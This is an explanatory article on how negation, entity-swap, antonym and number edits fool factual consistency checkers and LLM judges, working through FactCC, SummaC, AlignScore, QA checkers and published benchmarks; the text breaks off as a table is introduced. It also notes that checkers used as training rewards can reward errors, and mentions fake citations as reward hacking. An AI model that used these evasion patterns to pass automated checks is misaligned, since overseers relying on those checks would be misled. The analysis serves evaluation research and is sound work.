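# Negation, entity-swap and number-edit attacks on factual consistency checkers

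## What the edits are and how a checker's failure is measured

A factual consistency checker is a program that takes a source text and a claim and returns a verdict or a score on whether the source supports the claim. The source may be a news article and the claim a sentence from an automatic summary of it, or the source may be a research paper and the claim a sentence that cites it. Some checkers are trained classifiers, some compare the texts sentence by sentence, and some use question answering. Others, known as LLM judges, are general language models that are given both texts and asked for a verdict.

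A falsifying edit takes a claim that the source supports, often a sentence copied nearly word for word, and makes one small change so that the source no longer supports it. An attacker or researcher inserts a "not", swaps a name, or alters a number or date. Almost every word still matches the source. Published results disagree on how often checkers still rate such claims as supported and on which edit they miss most often, partly because researchers make the edits differently and partly because they report different measures. The definitions therefore matter more here than usual.

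### Support and truth

Suppose a source consists of one sentence, "Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019," but Smith spent that day in Rome. A correct checker accepts the claim that Smith was in Paris because the source supports it, even though it is false. It rejects the claim that Smith was in Rome, which is true but unsupported.

Most of the field defines consistency relative to the source. In *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that puts eleven older datasets into one format, a text counts as consistent only if all its factual information agrees with the source, regardless of what is true in the real world. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the paper that introduced the checker FactCC, ask for adherence to the source "without guarantee that the information is true". Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*,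 call a summary that adds correct background information from elsewhere "accurate but inconsistent". In tests of checkers, then, a "false" claim is one that the source does not support.

Researchers agree more on the idea than on the terms for it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers use "factuality" for agreement with the source and others for agreement with world knowledge. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the former and "factuality" for the latter, but many papers with "factuality" in the title measure whether the source supports the text.

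LLM judges can confuse whether a claim is supported by the source with whether it is true in the world. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score summaries of documents that agreed with common knowledge and of documents that contradicted it. With the ordinary documents, the model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the contrary documents, where the unsupported summary was the one that was true in the world, this rose to 3.1%, which is still rare. In an edit test, the same confusion can improve a judge's results. An edit to a well-known fact usually makes it untrue in the world as well, so a judge that already knows the fact can reject the edited claim without consulting the source, though background knowledge doesn't help with a claim about Smith.

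### The edits

A negation edit adds or removes a negating word such as "not". An entity swap replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another name. A number or date edit changes a figure, a day or a year. Kryściński and colleagues used a program to make all of these edits. In their examples, "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted", "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", and a lien of $12.6 million became one of $3.45 million.

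Entity swaps are either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic swap takes the new name from elsewhere in the same source document, and an extrinsic swap takes it from outside. The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which calls errors intrinsic if they misuse material from the document and extrinsic if they add material the document lacks.

Antonym substitution, such as changing "the fridge is closed" to "the fridge is open", also reverses the meaning of a sentence, but without a negating word. It needs a separate count because a checker could learn to flag every sentence containing "not", do very well on negation edits, and still fail to recognize that "open" and "closed" are opposites.

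The edits also differ in whether they contradict the source. "Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019" does, but "Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2018" is merely unsupported, since Smith could have been there on both dates. Even the Rome claim is compatible with the source if Smith travelled between the two cities that day. *TRUE* and Laban and colleagues label both contradicted and unmentioned claims "inconsistent", which suits a yes-or-no question about support. But a checker that mainly looks for contradictions has less to find in a changed year than in an inserted "not".

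Labelling choices of this kind can change how checkers rank against each other. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows this in a related task, checking bibliography entries. Its test set includes real papers cited with the wrong venue or a shortened author list. Removing these entries changed the rank of 12 of 20 tool configurations. Counting every flag on them as a false accusation changed the rank of 16, and a different configuration came first.

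### Why shared words cannot catch them

The cheapest conceivable checker counts how many of the claim's words occur in the source. Here is what it makes of Smith (all claims invented):

| Claim | Change | Claim words found in the source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019 | none | 8 of 8 (100%) | yes |
| Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019 | negation | 8 of 9 (89%) | no |
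| Smith was in Rome on 12 March 2019 | entity swap | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | no |
| Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2018 | date edit | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | no |
| Smith spent part of March 2019 in Paris | honest rewording | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | yes |

Any cut-off low enough to accept the accurate rewording also accepts all three falsehoods. Intrinsic swaps are even harder to catch with a cut-off. If the source also mentioned that Jones was in Rome, the Rome claim would score 8 of 8. Edits to long sentences are harder to catch too, because changing one word in a sentence of forty leaves 97.5% of the words intact.

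*MEMWM* (2026), a paper on language models that predict what an agent will observe after its next action, reports a stress test from August 2026. The test deliberately corrupted real observations from three simulated environments (a household, a set of science tasks and a web shop), aiming for 50 examples of each kind of corruption. The results were scored with word F1, which combines the share of the prediction's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the prediction. Word F1 averaged 0.925 after swaps of objects, locations and other entities, and 0.934 after changes to identifiers, prices, numbers and options. A measure that extracts the stated facts and compares them fell to 0.151 on the swaps and stayed at 1.000 on harmless rewordings.

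The texts in that test were predicted environment states, such as an inventory of items on a kitchen countertop, rather than summary claims. The arithmetic therefore applies to summaries, but the exact values do not.

Word overlap can catch ordinary mistakes, which makes its failure on small edits easy to overlook. The same paper compared word F1 with a human annotator's judgements of real household predictions, and word F1 ranked a faithful prediction above an unfaithful one about 98% of the time. *TRUE* shows a similar spread across datasets. On BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies in which the unsupported replies share far fewer words with the source, word F1 ranked the pair correctly 86% of the time. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, built partly by swapping words, it did so 51% of the time, which is about chance.

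A rule that checks only whether a number is present has the same weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers written by AI research agents. Many of the wrong numbers in these papers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment. A check for whether a number occurred anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

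### Measuring the failure

Most checkers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as "supported". Suppose a checker with a threshold of 0.5 scores four minimal pairs, each made of a supported claim and a twin that differs only in the edit. The invented scores, with the supported claim first in each pair, are 0.95 and 0.85, 0.90 and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.30, and 0.40 and 0.70.

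The false-support rate is the share of false edited claims that the checker accepts. Two of the four edited claims clear the threshold, with scores of 0.85 and 0.70, so the rate is 50%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Here the checker accepts three of four supported claims and rejects two of their four unsupported twins, so its balanced accuracy is (75% + 50%) / 2 = 62.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

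AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores above a randomly chosen unsupported one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Four supported and four unsupported claims give 16 comparisons. The supported claims at 0.95 and 0.90 each score above all four unsupported twins, the one at 0.80 scores above three, and the one at 0.40 scores above two. That makes 13 of 16, for an AUC of 81%.

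Now keep the scores and move the threshold:

| The checker accepts | False-support rate | Supported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 81% |
| scores of 0.50 and above | 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 81% |
| scores of 0.88 and above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 81% |
| nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 81% |

A false-support rate is meaningful only alongside the share of true claims the checker accepts at the same threshold. Otherwise, a useless checker that rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

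*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) compared checkers' AUC with the accuracy a user would get after setting the threshold on other datasets. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, FactCC had a decent AUC of 75.9% but an accuracy of only 18.4%. *TRUE* reports that 81.6% of the SummEval summaries are consistent, so a checker that rejected every summary would also have an accuracy of 18.4%. FactCC's accuracy matches the figure for rejecting everything, to the decimal, on three other summary datasets in the comparison too, so it was almost certainly rejecting all or nearly all summaries. On MNBM, where only 10.2% of summaries are consistent, rejecting everything would give an accuracy of 89.8% and make the checker appear excellent.

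Balanced accuracy removes that distortion, which is why Laban and colleagues chose it. The share of consistent summaries in their six datasets runs from about 6% to 91%, but a checker that gives every summary the same verdict scores 50% balanced accuracy on each. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a checker tends to accept unsupported summaries or reject supported ones, and that difference matters to someone worried about edited claims. Their best checker averaged 74.4%. If it accepted 95% of supported summaries, its false-support rate would be 46%; if it accepted only 60%, the rate would be 11%.

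*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks the claims in research papers. It reports both the false-support rate and "coverage", the share of supported claims that the system also labels supported. The system accepts 6.8% of the problematic claims, against 15.3% for Codex, a general coding agent, but its coverage is somewhat lower, at 77.6% against 81.7%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a much stricter checker. Of the 85 numerical claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right result. The other seven are 8% of the certified claims, which is not comparable to a false-support rate because that rate is a share of the false claims. The checker certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated, and most of those it declined were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so a refusal is weak evidence against a claim.

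### Where checkers do their work

The oldest of these uses is rating summaries, where researchers rely on checkers such as SummaC, AlignScore and LLM judges because having people compare every summary with its source is slow and expensive. A more recent use is checking citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that an automatic look-up of cited works agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a work can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that in legal texts a checker may accept a source that shares a proposition's topic but doesn't support the proposition itself. Swapping a name or adding "not" exploits the same weakness. Checkers also supply rewards in training. Laban and colleagues list several earlier projects that trained summarisation models by reinforcement learning,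 with a consistency score as part of the reward. A false acceptance does more damage there than in a table of results, because it rewards the model for an error and so encourages the model to repeat it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers used as training rewards, concludes that those built on language models lean towards accepting, and cites one that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of right ones.

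## How each kind of checker computes support, and where an edit can be lost

Counting shared words can't expose a small edit, so the checkers in use compute support in more elaborate ways. Each procedure has steps where the effect of an edit can shrink or vanish, and most of these steps are visible in its design. The weaknesses derived below are predictions to be tested, because the language model inside a checker may be good enough to make up for them.

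### FactCC

Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC from BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT takes the source document and one claim sentence together, and a single added layer uses its output to label the claim consistent or inconsistent. They used the whole document because a claim may combine several source sentences, and a pronoun in one sentence may refer to a name in another. But no step in the procedure picks out the relevant passage or matches the claim's names to the source's, so what FactCC flags depends on its training examples.

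There were about a million of these examples, roughly half of them false. A program drew random sentences from news articles, reworded some by translating them into another language and back, and made the false ones by swapping pronouns or applying the negation, name and number edits described above. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) point out in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* that the program never replaced a verb, an adjective or a common noun, so the training data contains nothing like antonym substitution. FactCC should therefore do badly on that edit.

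An inserted "not" should be much easier for FactCC to catch. The program that made its training data negated sentences by adding "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb, or by deleting an existing negation. Most news sentences are affirmative, so most of these edits were probably insertions, which would make "not" by itself a good sign that a claim is false. If FactCC learned that, it will catch inserted negations, do worse on deleted ones and reject some true claims because they contain "not".

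For name swaps, the program drew replacements at random from a single pool of people, places and institutions in the same article, which is how a football coach came to be called Bordeaux. Dates and other figures also shared a pool, so a price could replace a year. FactCC could learn to reject the Bordeaux claim because a city can't be a coach, without comparing the claim to the source. If it did, it should handle implausible swaps better than plausible ones, such as one coach for another.

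FactCC can also miss evidence because it cuts its input at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 400 English words. Chen and colleagues examined 140 of its wrong verdicts and attributed 3.3% of them to this cut. In their example, FactCC rejected a true claim about a clinical trial whose evidence came after the cutoff.

The cut can also remove the evidence needed to catch a falsifying edit. Suppose the sentence about Smith's day in Paris comes 600 words into an article. The part that FactCC processes then contains no evidence for either "Smith was in Paris" or "Smith was in Rome". If the opening paragraphs mention Rome but not Paris, the false claim matches the visible text better than the true one. So an intrinsic swap in a claim about the end of a long article should be especially hard to catch. Training may have made this worse, because the program picked sentences from anywhere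 in an article. If the same cut applied during training, FactCC had to label sentences from beyond it by their wording alone.

### SummaC

Laban and colleagues built SummaC on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. An NLI model returns three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. These models are trained mostly on single sentences and seem to work less well on whole documents. In one example from Laban and colleagues, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary is not supported by the four-sentence document, but an NLI model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

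SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. With M source sentences and N claim sentences, this gives a table of M × N entailment probabilities, where E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails claim sentence j. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", since it needs no further training), keeps the highest probability for each claim sentence and takes the mean:

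score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

In the example, the three summary sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a mean of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the mean would be 0.985.

An edit is most obviously lost when a checker averages its sentence scores. In a five-sentence summary, for example, four sentences might be copied faithfully and score 0.98 each, while the fifth has a swapped name and the NLI model correctly gives it 0.05. The mean is (4 × 0.98 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.79, which passes a threshold of 0.5. A summary with only one faithful sentence and the edited one would also pass, at (0.98 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.515. With these scores, the edit lowers the mean of an N-sentence summary by 0.93/N, so its effect shrinks as the summary gets longer.

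Researchers usually tune the threshold on labelled data, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But a higher threshold can also reject accurate summaries. If an accurate summary that rewords the source scores 0.75 on every sentence, its mean is 0.75, and any threshold that rejects the edited copy at 0.79 also rejects the accurate summary. Dilution matters less when ranking minimal pairs, because the unedited original at 0.98 still scores higher than the edited copy. It doesn't arise if the claim is a single sentence, so the same checker could look good in a test on single sentences and poor in a test on whole summaries.

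Ramprasad and Wallace tested a similar prediction. They took summaries that contained an error and added random sentences from the source, which are true but don't correct the error. Most of the checkers they tried raised their scores disproportionately, in many cases by at least as much as for an actual correction. The exceptions were the LLM judge and QuestEval, a question-answering checker. These results are consistent with the effect of averaging, but they don't show that averaging is the only cause.

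Taking the maximum creates a second way to miss an edit, and the risk grows with the length of the source. Suppose the NLI model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of all pairs, independently of each other. With four source sentences, a false claim has a 4% chance of getting at least one wrongly high score. With fifty, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Real errors aren't independent, and they probably cluster on the sentences that resemble the claim, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

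Splitting the source into sentences also separates pronouns from the names they refer to. If the source has "Jones left on Monday. He was in Rome by noon," the second sentence alone doesn't contradict "Smith was in Rome by noon." An accurate NLI model would label the pair "neither", but a model biased toward finding support could label the claim supported. Checkers that split the source will probably miss more name swaps where the source uses a pronoun.

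Laban and colleagues themselves worried about relying on one extreme value per sentence, so their second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all of them. It sorts the M probabilities for each claim sentence into 50 bins of equal width, counts how many fall into each, and combines the counts with learned weights:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ Σₕ wₕ × b(h, j)

Here b(h, j) is the number of source sentences whose score for claim sentence j falls into bin h, and wₕ is the weight of that bin. With five bins, scores of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The weights are learned from 10,000 of FactCC's program-generated examples. SummaC-Conv should be harder to fool with a single high score, but it still averages over the claim's sentences, so the other sentences can still dilute a low score for the edited one. If the NLI model scores an edited sentence at 0.95 against the source sentence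 it came from, no choice of weights will let SummaC-Conv detect the edit.

### The overlap shortcut in entailment models

SummaC thus depends on its NLI model to detect the edit. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) gave an early reason to doubt that it would. They suspected that NLI models had learned to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Such a model would correctly accept "The actor paid the judge" given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly accept it given "The actor was paid by the judge".

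Few training examples contradicted this rule. MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 training pairs written by crowd workers, contained 2,158 pairs that fitted the rule and only 261 that broke it. In 133 of those 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about "not" and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

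McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30 sentence templates and 1,000 examples of each. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates but not in the other half, even though it contains every word of the hypothesis there too. The templates fall into three groups. In the "lexical overlap" group, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. In the "subsequence" group, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"). In the "constituent" group, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary to make every hypothesis plausible, so a model couldn't reject one for being absurd.

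They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The figures are accuracies:

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (processes words in sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
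| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

In the terms of the previous section, BERT had a false-support rate of 84–96% and a balanced accuracy of about 55% on HANS. It accepted every false hypothesis that only swapped the premise's two nouns, such as "The lawyer called the judge" for the premise "The judge called the lawyer". Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, but their mistakes fell about equally on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they weren't following the models' rule.

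The training data was mostly at fault. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built on the HANS templates, BERT reached 100% in every group. It is less clear how much BERT learned beyond those templates. In one run they withheld the true passive sentences but kept the false ones, and BERT rejected every true passive, apparently because all the passives it had seen were false. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on false hypotheses from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

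Exchanging two nouns is the simplest kind of entity swap, so the HANS results predict that checkers built on NLI will miss swaps that reuse the source's own names. These checkers should catch an inserted "not", since McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that NLI models learn to treat the word itself as a sign of contradiction. HANS contains no altered numbers.

The first attempts to apply NLI models to summaries went badly. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and got 51.5% balanced accuracy on real summary sentences. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found almost no correlation between an NLI model's scores and human judgements of summaries, and blamed the overlap shortcut. Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch between training on sentences and testing on documents. These explanations can both be right, because a document of fifty sentences contains nearly all the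 words of any claim about it. Splitting the document into sentences reduces the mismatch and also the word overlap that a model can rely on.

Newer checkers have been trained on data that targets this weakness. SummaC's NLI model was trained partly on VitaminC, a collection of closely matched pairs with opposite labels, and AlignScore's training data included PAWS, where word overlap did no better than chance. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, report an AUC on PAWS of 88.2% for SummaC and 98.3% for AlignScore. The second figure overstates AlignScore's ability, because the test pairs resemble its training data, but the weakness is clearly avoidable.

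Reliance on surface features hasn't gone away entirely either. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier on features such as word overlap and used it to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. All six checkers they tested did best on the easy summaries. SummaC-Conv and QuestEval did much worse on the medium ones, while AlignScore and the LLM judge did better there but struggled on the hard ones. I think this is weaker evidence than HANS, because the hard summaries are those that the small classifier confidently got wrong. Some of them may have the wrong human label, in which case even a perfect checker would be marked wrong.

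### AlignScore

AlignScore uses the same arithmetic as SummaC-ZS with larger pieces of source. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the checker splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. A model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, then scores every chunk against every claim sentence. That model learned from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven tasks, among them NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. If A(k, j) is the probability that chunk k supports claim sentence j, then:

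score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxₖ A(k, j)

Taking the mean has the same effect as before, and a five-sentence summary with one false sentence still scores 0.79. Larger chunks help because a pronoun and the name it refers to are usually in the same chunk, but they also contain more of the source's names.

Suppose one chunk contains "Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019" and another, several paragraphs later, contains "Jones was in Rome on 12 March 2019. Smith rang him that evening." The scores here are invented:

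| Claim | Chunk with Smith in Paris | Chunk with Jones in Rome | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Smith was in Rome on 12 March 2019 (intrinsic swap) | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Smith was in Oslo on 12 March 2019 (extrinsic swap) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019 (negation) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The chunk about Jones contains every word of the Rome claim, so a model that favours word overlap at all will score the claim too high against that chunk. The chunk about Smith contradicts the claim, and the model correctly gives it a score of 0.04. Taking the maximum discards that score, so evidence against a claim never lowers the result if another chunk appears to support it. Oslo appears nowhere in the source, so no chunk raises the extrinsic swap's score in this way. SummaC also takes the maximum, but it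 would make this error only if a single sentence mentioned both Smith and Rome.

So AlignScore should accept intrinsic swaps more often than extrinsic ones, and the gap should widen in long sources that mention many people and places. If the source fits into one chunk, there is no competing chunk and this weakness can't appear, so a test on short sources would understate it. Nothing in the design suggests particular trouble with misspelt names or reformatted numbers, yet Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore fails on both.

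### Question-answering checkers

A question-answering checker turns the claim into questions, answers them from the source, and compares the answers with the claim. FEQA, which Durmus and colleagues built, first hides one noun phrase or name in the claim. A language model then writes a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A second model looks for the answer in the source, and word F1 measures how well that answer matches the hidden phrase. FEQA repeats this for each phrase and averages the scores.

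*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) kept this sequence and tested alternatives for each part. In one example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but the Bucks in the summary. The checker hides "the Bucks", generates "Who did the Knicks beat?", gets "the Rockets" from the source and scores the match between the two answers at 0.20. It also discards questions it can't answer from the summary itself, and gives zero to those it can't answer from the source. Fabbri and colleagues found that this check for unanswerable questions and the quality of the questions are both critical to the checker's performance.

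The checker never hides a verb or a "not". For the claim "Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019", it asks about Smith, Paris and the date. FEQA's questions stay close to the claim's wording, so the first would probably be "Who was not in Paris on 12 March 2019?" A model that accounted for the "not" would find no answer in the source. A model that looks for the best-matching sentence would find "Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019" and return "Smith". The claim's answer is also "Smith", so the score would be perfect.

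The table shows the support computed for each of the three edits, using one question each for who, where and when, scored by word F1. The "matching" model returns the answer from the most similar sentence, even if the question contains a false detail. The "careful" model marks such a question unanswerable, which scores zero.

| Claim | Score with a matching model | Score with a careful model |
|---|---|---|
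| Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 | 0 |
| Smith was in Rome on 12 March 2019 | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2018 | (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.89 | (0 + 0 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.22 |

A swapped name can always be exposed by the question that asks for it, because that question contains no error. For example, either model answers "Where was Smith on 12 March 2019?" with "Paris". No question exposes a negation in this way, so question-answering checkers should catch swaps more reliably than negations, and should miss antonyms for the same reason. QAFactEval should be less affected than FEQA because it checks for unanswerable questions. But in a long claim with eight phrases to ask about, even a swap may produce a mismatch on only one of the eight questions.

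The changed year scores 0.67 because "12 March 2018" and "12 March 2019" share two words out of three. Durmus and colleagues mention the opposite problem, in which correct answers from the two texts match poorly, such as "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Word F1 gives that pair about 0.4, so the wrong date scores higher than the correct name. Fabbri and colleagues tried replacing word F1 with a scorer trained on 40,000 human judgements of answers. This could in principle fix both cases, but testing is needed to show whether it separates 2018 from 2019.

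Question generation and answering also produce errors of their own. In a hand-checked sample of 100 of FEQA's question-answer pairs, about 94% of the questions were sound, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. Many of its errors came from misjudging whether a question had an answer at all, and checking a negated claim depends on that judgement.

Fabbri and colleagues also combined QAFactEval's scores with SummaC's, and the combination did better than either alone, as one would expect if the two designs miss different errors.

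### LLM judges

An LLM judge assesses support by replying to a prompt, with no fixed formula. A researcher writes the prompt, which contains the source, the claim and an instruction, and a small program extracts a verdict or a number from the reply. Ramprasad and Wallace asked GPT-4o-mini for a score. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the claim was consistent with the source, lacked evidence or contained contradictions. They also list other researchers' prompts that ask the model to reason step by step first, or to check one sentence at a time.

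The whole source and the whole claim can fit into the prompt, so the judge doesn't have to discard a contradicting passage, as AlignScore's maximum does, or skip the verb, as FEQA's questions do. But the design also doesn't ensure that the judge checks every name and date. Apart from the effect of background knowledge described earlier, the design therefore supports only modest predictions, most of them about the prompt.

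Asking a judge to rate a whole summary can bring the dilution back in a less exact form. If a five-sentence summary has one wrong date, 85 out of 100 is a reasonable answer to "How consistent is this summary?", and 85 will pass most thresholds. Asking whether the source supports every statement reduces this risk, and checking each sentence separately reduces it further. A prompt that asks only about contradictions makes the judge more likely to accept a changed year, though not an inserted negation.

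A program that extracts the verdict by searching the judge's reply for the word "consistent" will also find it inside "inconsistent" and record a correct rejection as an acceptance. If the reply is "Mostly consistent, apart from the date", the program may count the claim as supported even though the judge found the edit.

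## Tests with edits made by fixed rules

The easiest way to test these predictions is to have a program make the edits. It can produce thousands of false claims without human labelling, because every claim edited by a falsifying rule counts as false. The results depend on small choices in the rules, such as which names can replace which, and on the kind of claim being edited.

### The FactCC rules

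Kryściński and colleagues wrote their rules to produce training data for FactCC, but researchers have since used the output to test other checkers too. Suppose the source is "Smith was in Paris on 12 March 2019. Jones was waiting in Rome with 40 reporters." The program works like this:

1. It picks a sentence at random, say the first, and stores it as a true claim. It also stores a reworded version, which a translation system makes by going through French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English.
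2. A tagger marks the names (Smith, Paris, Jones, Rome) and the dates and numbers (12 March 2019, 40) in the claim and in the source.
3. For a name swap, the program replaces a random name in the claim with a different name from the source.
4. For a number swap, it does the same with the dates and numbers. The only alternative here is 40, so the claim becomes "Smith was in Paris on 40."
5. For a negation, it adds "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb, here "was", or removes a negation that is already there.
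6. For a pronoun swap, it replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, so "his wife" can become "your wife". The Smith sentence has no pronoun to swap.
7. Finally, it adds noise to true and false claims alike by occasionally doubling or dropping a word, as in "Snow was was predicted". Summarisation models make such slips, and Kryściński and colleagues wanted FactCC to tolerate them.

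Step 3 allows six swaps here, but only two make sense: "Jones was in Paris" and "Smith was in Rome". The other four include "Rome was in Paris" and "Smith was in Jones". A test built with these rules therefore contains many claims that a checker could reject without reading the source.

No step confirms that an edited claim is false. If the source also mentions that Jones joined Smith in Paris that day, "Jones was in Paris on 12 March 2019" is true but still gets the label "false". The noise step can also delete a "not" that the negation step added. The negation rule needs an auxiliary verb, so it can't negate "Smith left Paris".

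### Average scores after one to three errors

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) put errors into human-written reference summaries and measured how far each checker's average score fell. It used 500 source-summary pairs from each of three collections: XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC news), CNN/DailyMail (longer news summaries) and SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations).

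Their rules are more careful than FactCC's in two ways. A new name must have the same type as the old one, so a person's name can't be replaced with a city's. Their negation rule also handles verbs without an auxiliary, turning "bought" into "did not buy". They made both intrinsic and extrinsic swaps, but grouped them with pronoun swaps as "entity" errors when reporting results. The "non-entity" errors combine negations with antonyms of adjectives. There is no separate category for number edits.

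FEQA, the question-answering checker described above, reacted very differently to the two groups. The table gives its average scores:

| Collection | Unedited summary | Up to three entity errors | Up to three non-entity errors | Random unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 1.18 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 37.56 | 25.12 | 35.63 | 0.58 |
| SAMSum | 55.36 | 29.62 | 52.34 | 0.55 |

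The highest level allows up to three edits, but a short summary may not contain three things to edit. At this level, the XSum summaries received an average of 1.61 entity errors or 1.28 non-entity errors. Dividing the fall in score by these averages gives 7.5 points per entity error and 1.4 per non-entity error, about a fivefold difference. The difference is similar in the other two collections.

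This result is expected from FEQA's design, because its questions are about names and never about a verb, an adjective or a "not". SummaQA, which generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, showed the same pattern more weakly on XSum. Its word F1 fell from 4.48 to 3.13 with entity errors and to 4.14 with non-entity errors. BERTScore, which compares the two texts' words using a language model's internal representations, hardly distinguished the groups, falling from 83.76 to 83.21 with entity errors and to 83.26 with non-entity errors.

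On XSum, ROUGE-1, a measure of how many single words two texts share, rose from 10.61 to 10.92 as the summaries accumulated non-entity errors, although it should have fallen. The negation rule probably explains this, since "did not buy" contains two very common words that "bought" lacks, and a news article is likely to contain both. On the SAMSum conversations, ROUGE-1 fell from 26.55 to 25.58, perhaps because a short chat is less likely to contain the added words.

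Gabriel and colleagues summarised each checker's sensitivity by correlating the number of errors with the average score. I wouldn't rely much on these correlations. Each is based on three averages, and any three averages that decline steadily give a value near −1, however small the decline. On XSum, FEQA's correlation is −1.00 for both entity errors, which lower its average score by 12 points, and non-entity errors, which lower it by less than two.

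The averages are more informative, but they can't be converted into false-support rates. FEQA's average score fell from 27.87 to 15.81, which could mean that it scored every edited summary a little lower or half of them much lower. FEQA was sensitive to injected errors, but its scores had almost no correlation with the amount of error in summaries written by models.

### Antonyms, numbers and names in AdvFact

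Chen and colleagues built a larger set of tests, called AdvFact, and reported accuracies instead of average scores. They applied four kinds of edit to each of six collections of claims, which gave 24 test sets. One collection consists of sentences copied from news articles, one of reference summaries, and four of sentences written by summarisation models.

The six checkers tested were FactCC, FEQA, DAE and three entailment models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) trained on MNLI. DAE (dependency arc entailment) breaks a claim into grammatical links between pairs of words, judges whether the source supports each link, and averages the results.

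The antonym rule looks up verbs and adjectives in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists opposites. It turned "waited for the show to commence" into "waited for the show to end", and the White House into the "black house". All claims in the antonym sets are false, so a checker's false-support rate is simply 100% minus its accuracy. The unedited source sentences and reference summaries all count as true, which gives the share of true claims accepted. The table shows the percentage of claims that each checker accepted, worked out from the published accuracies:

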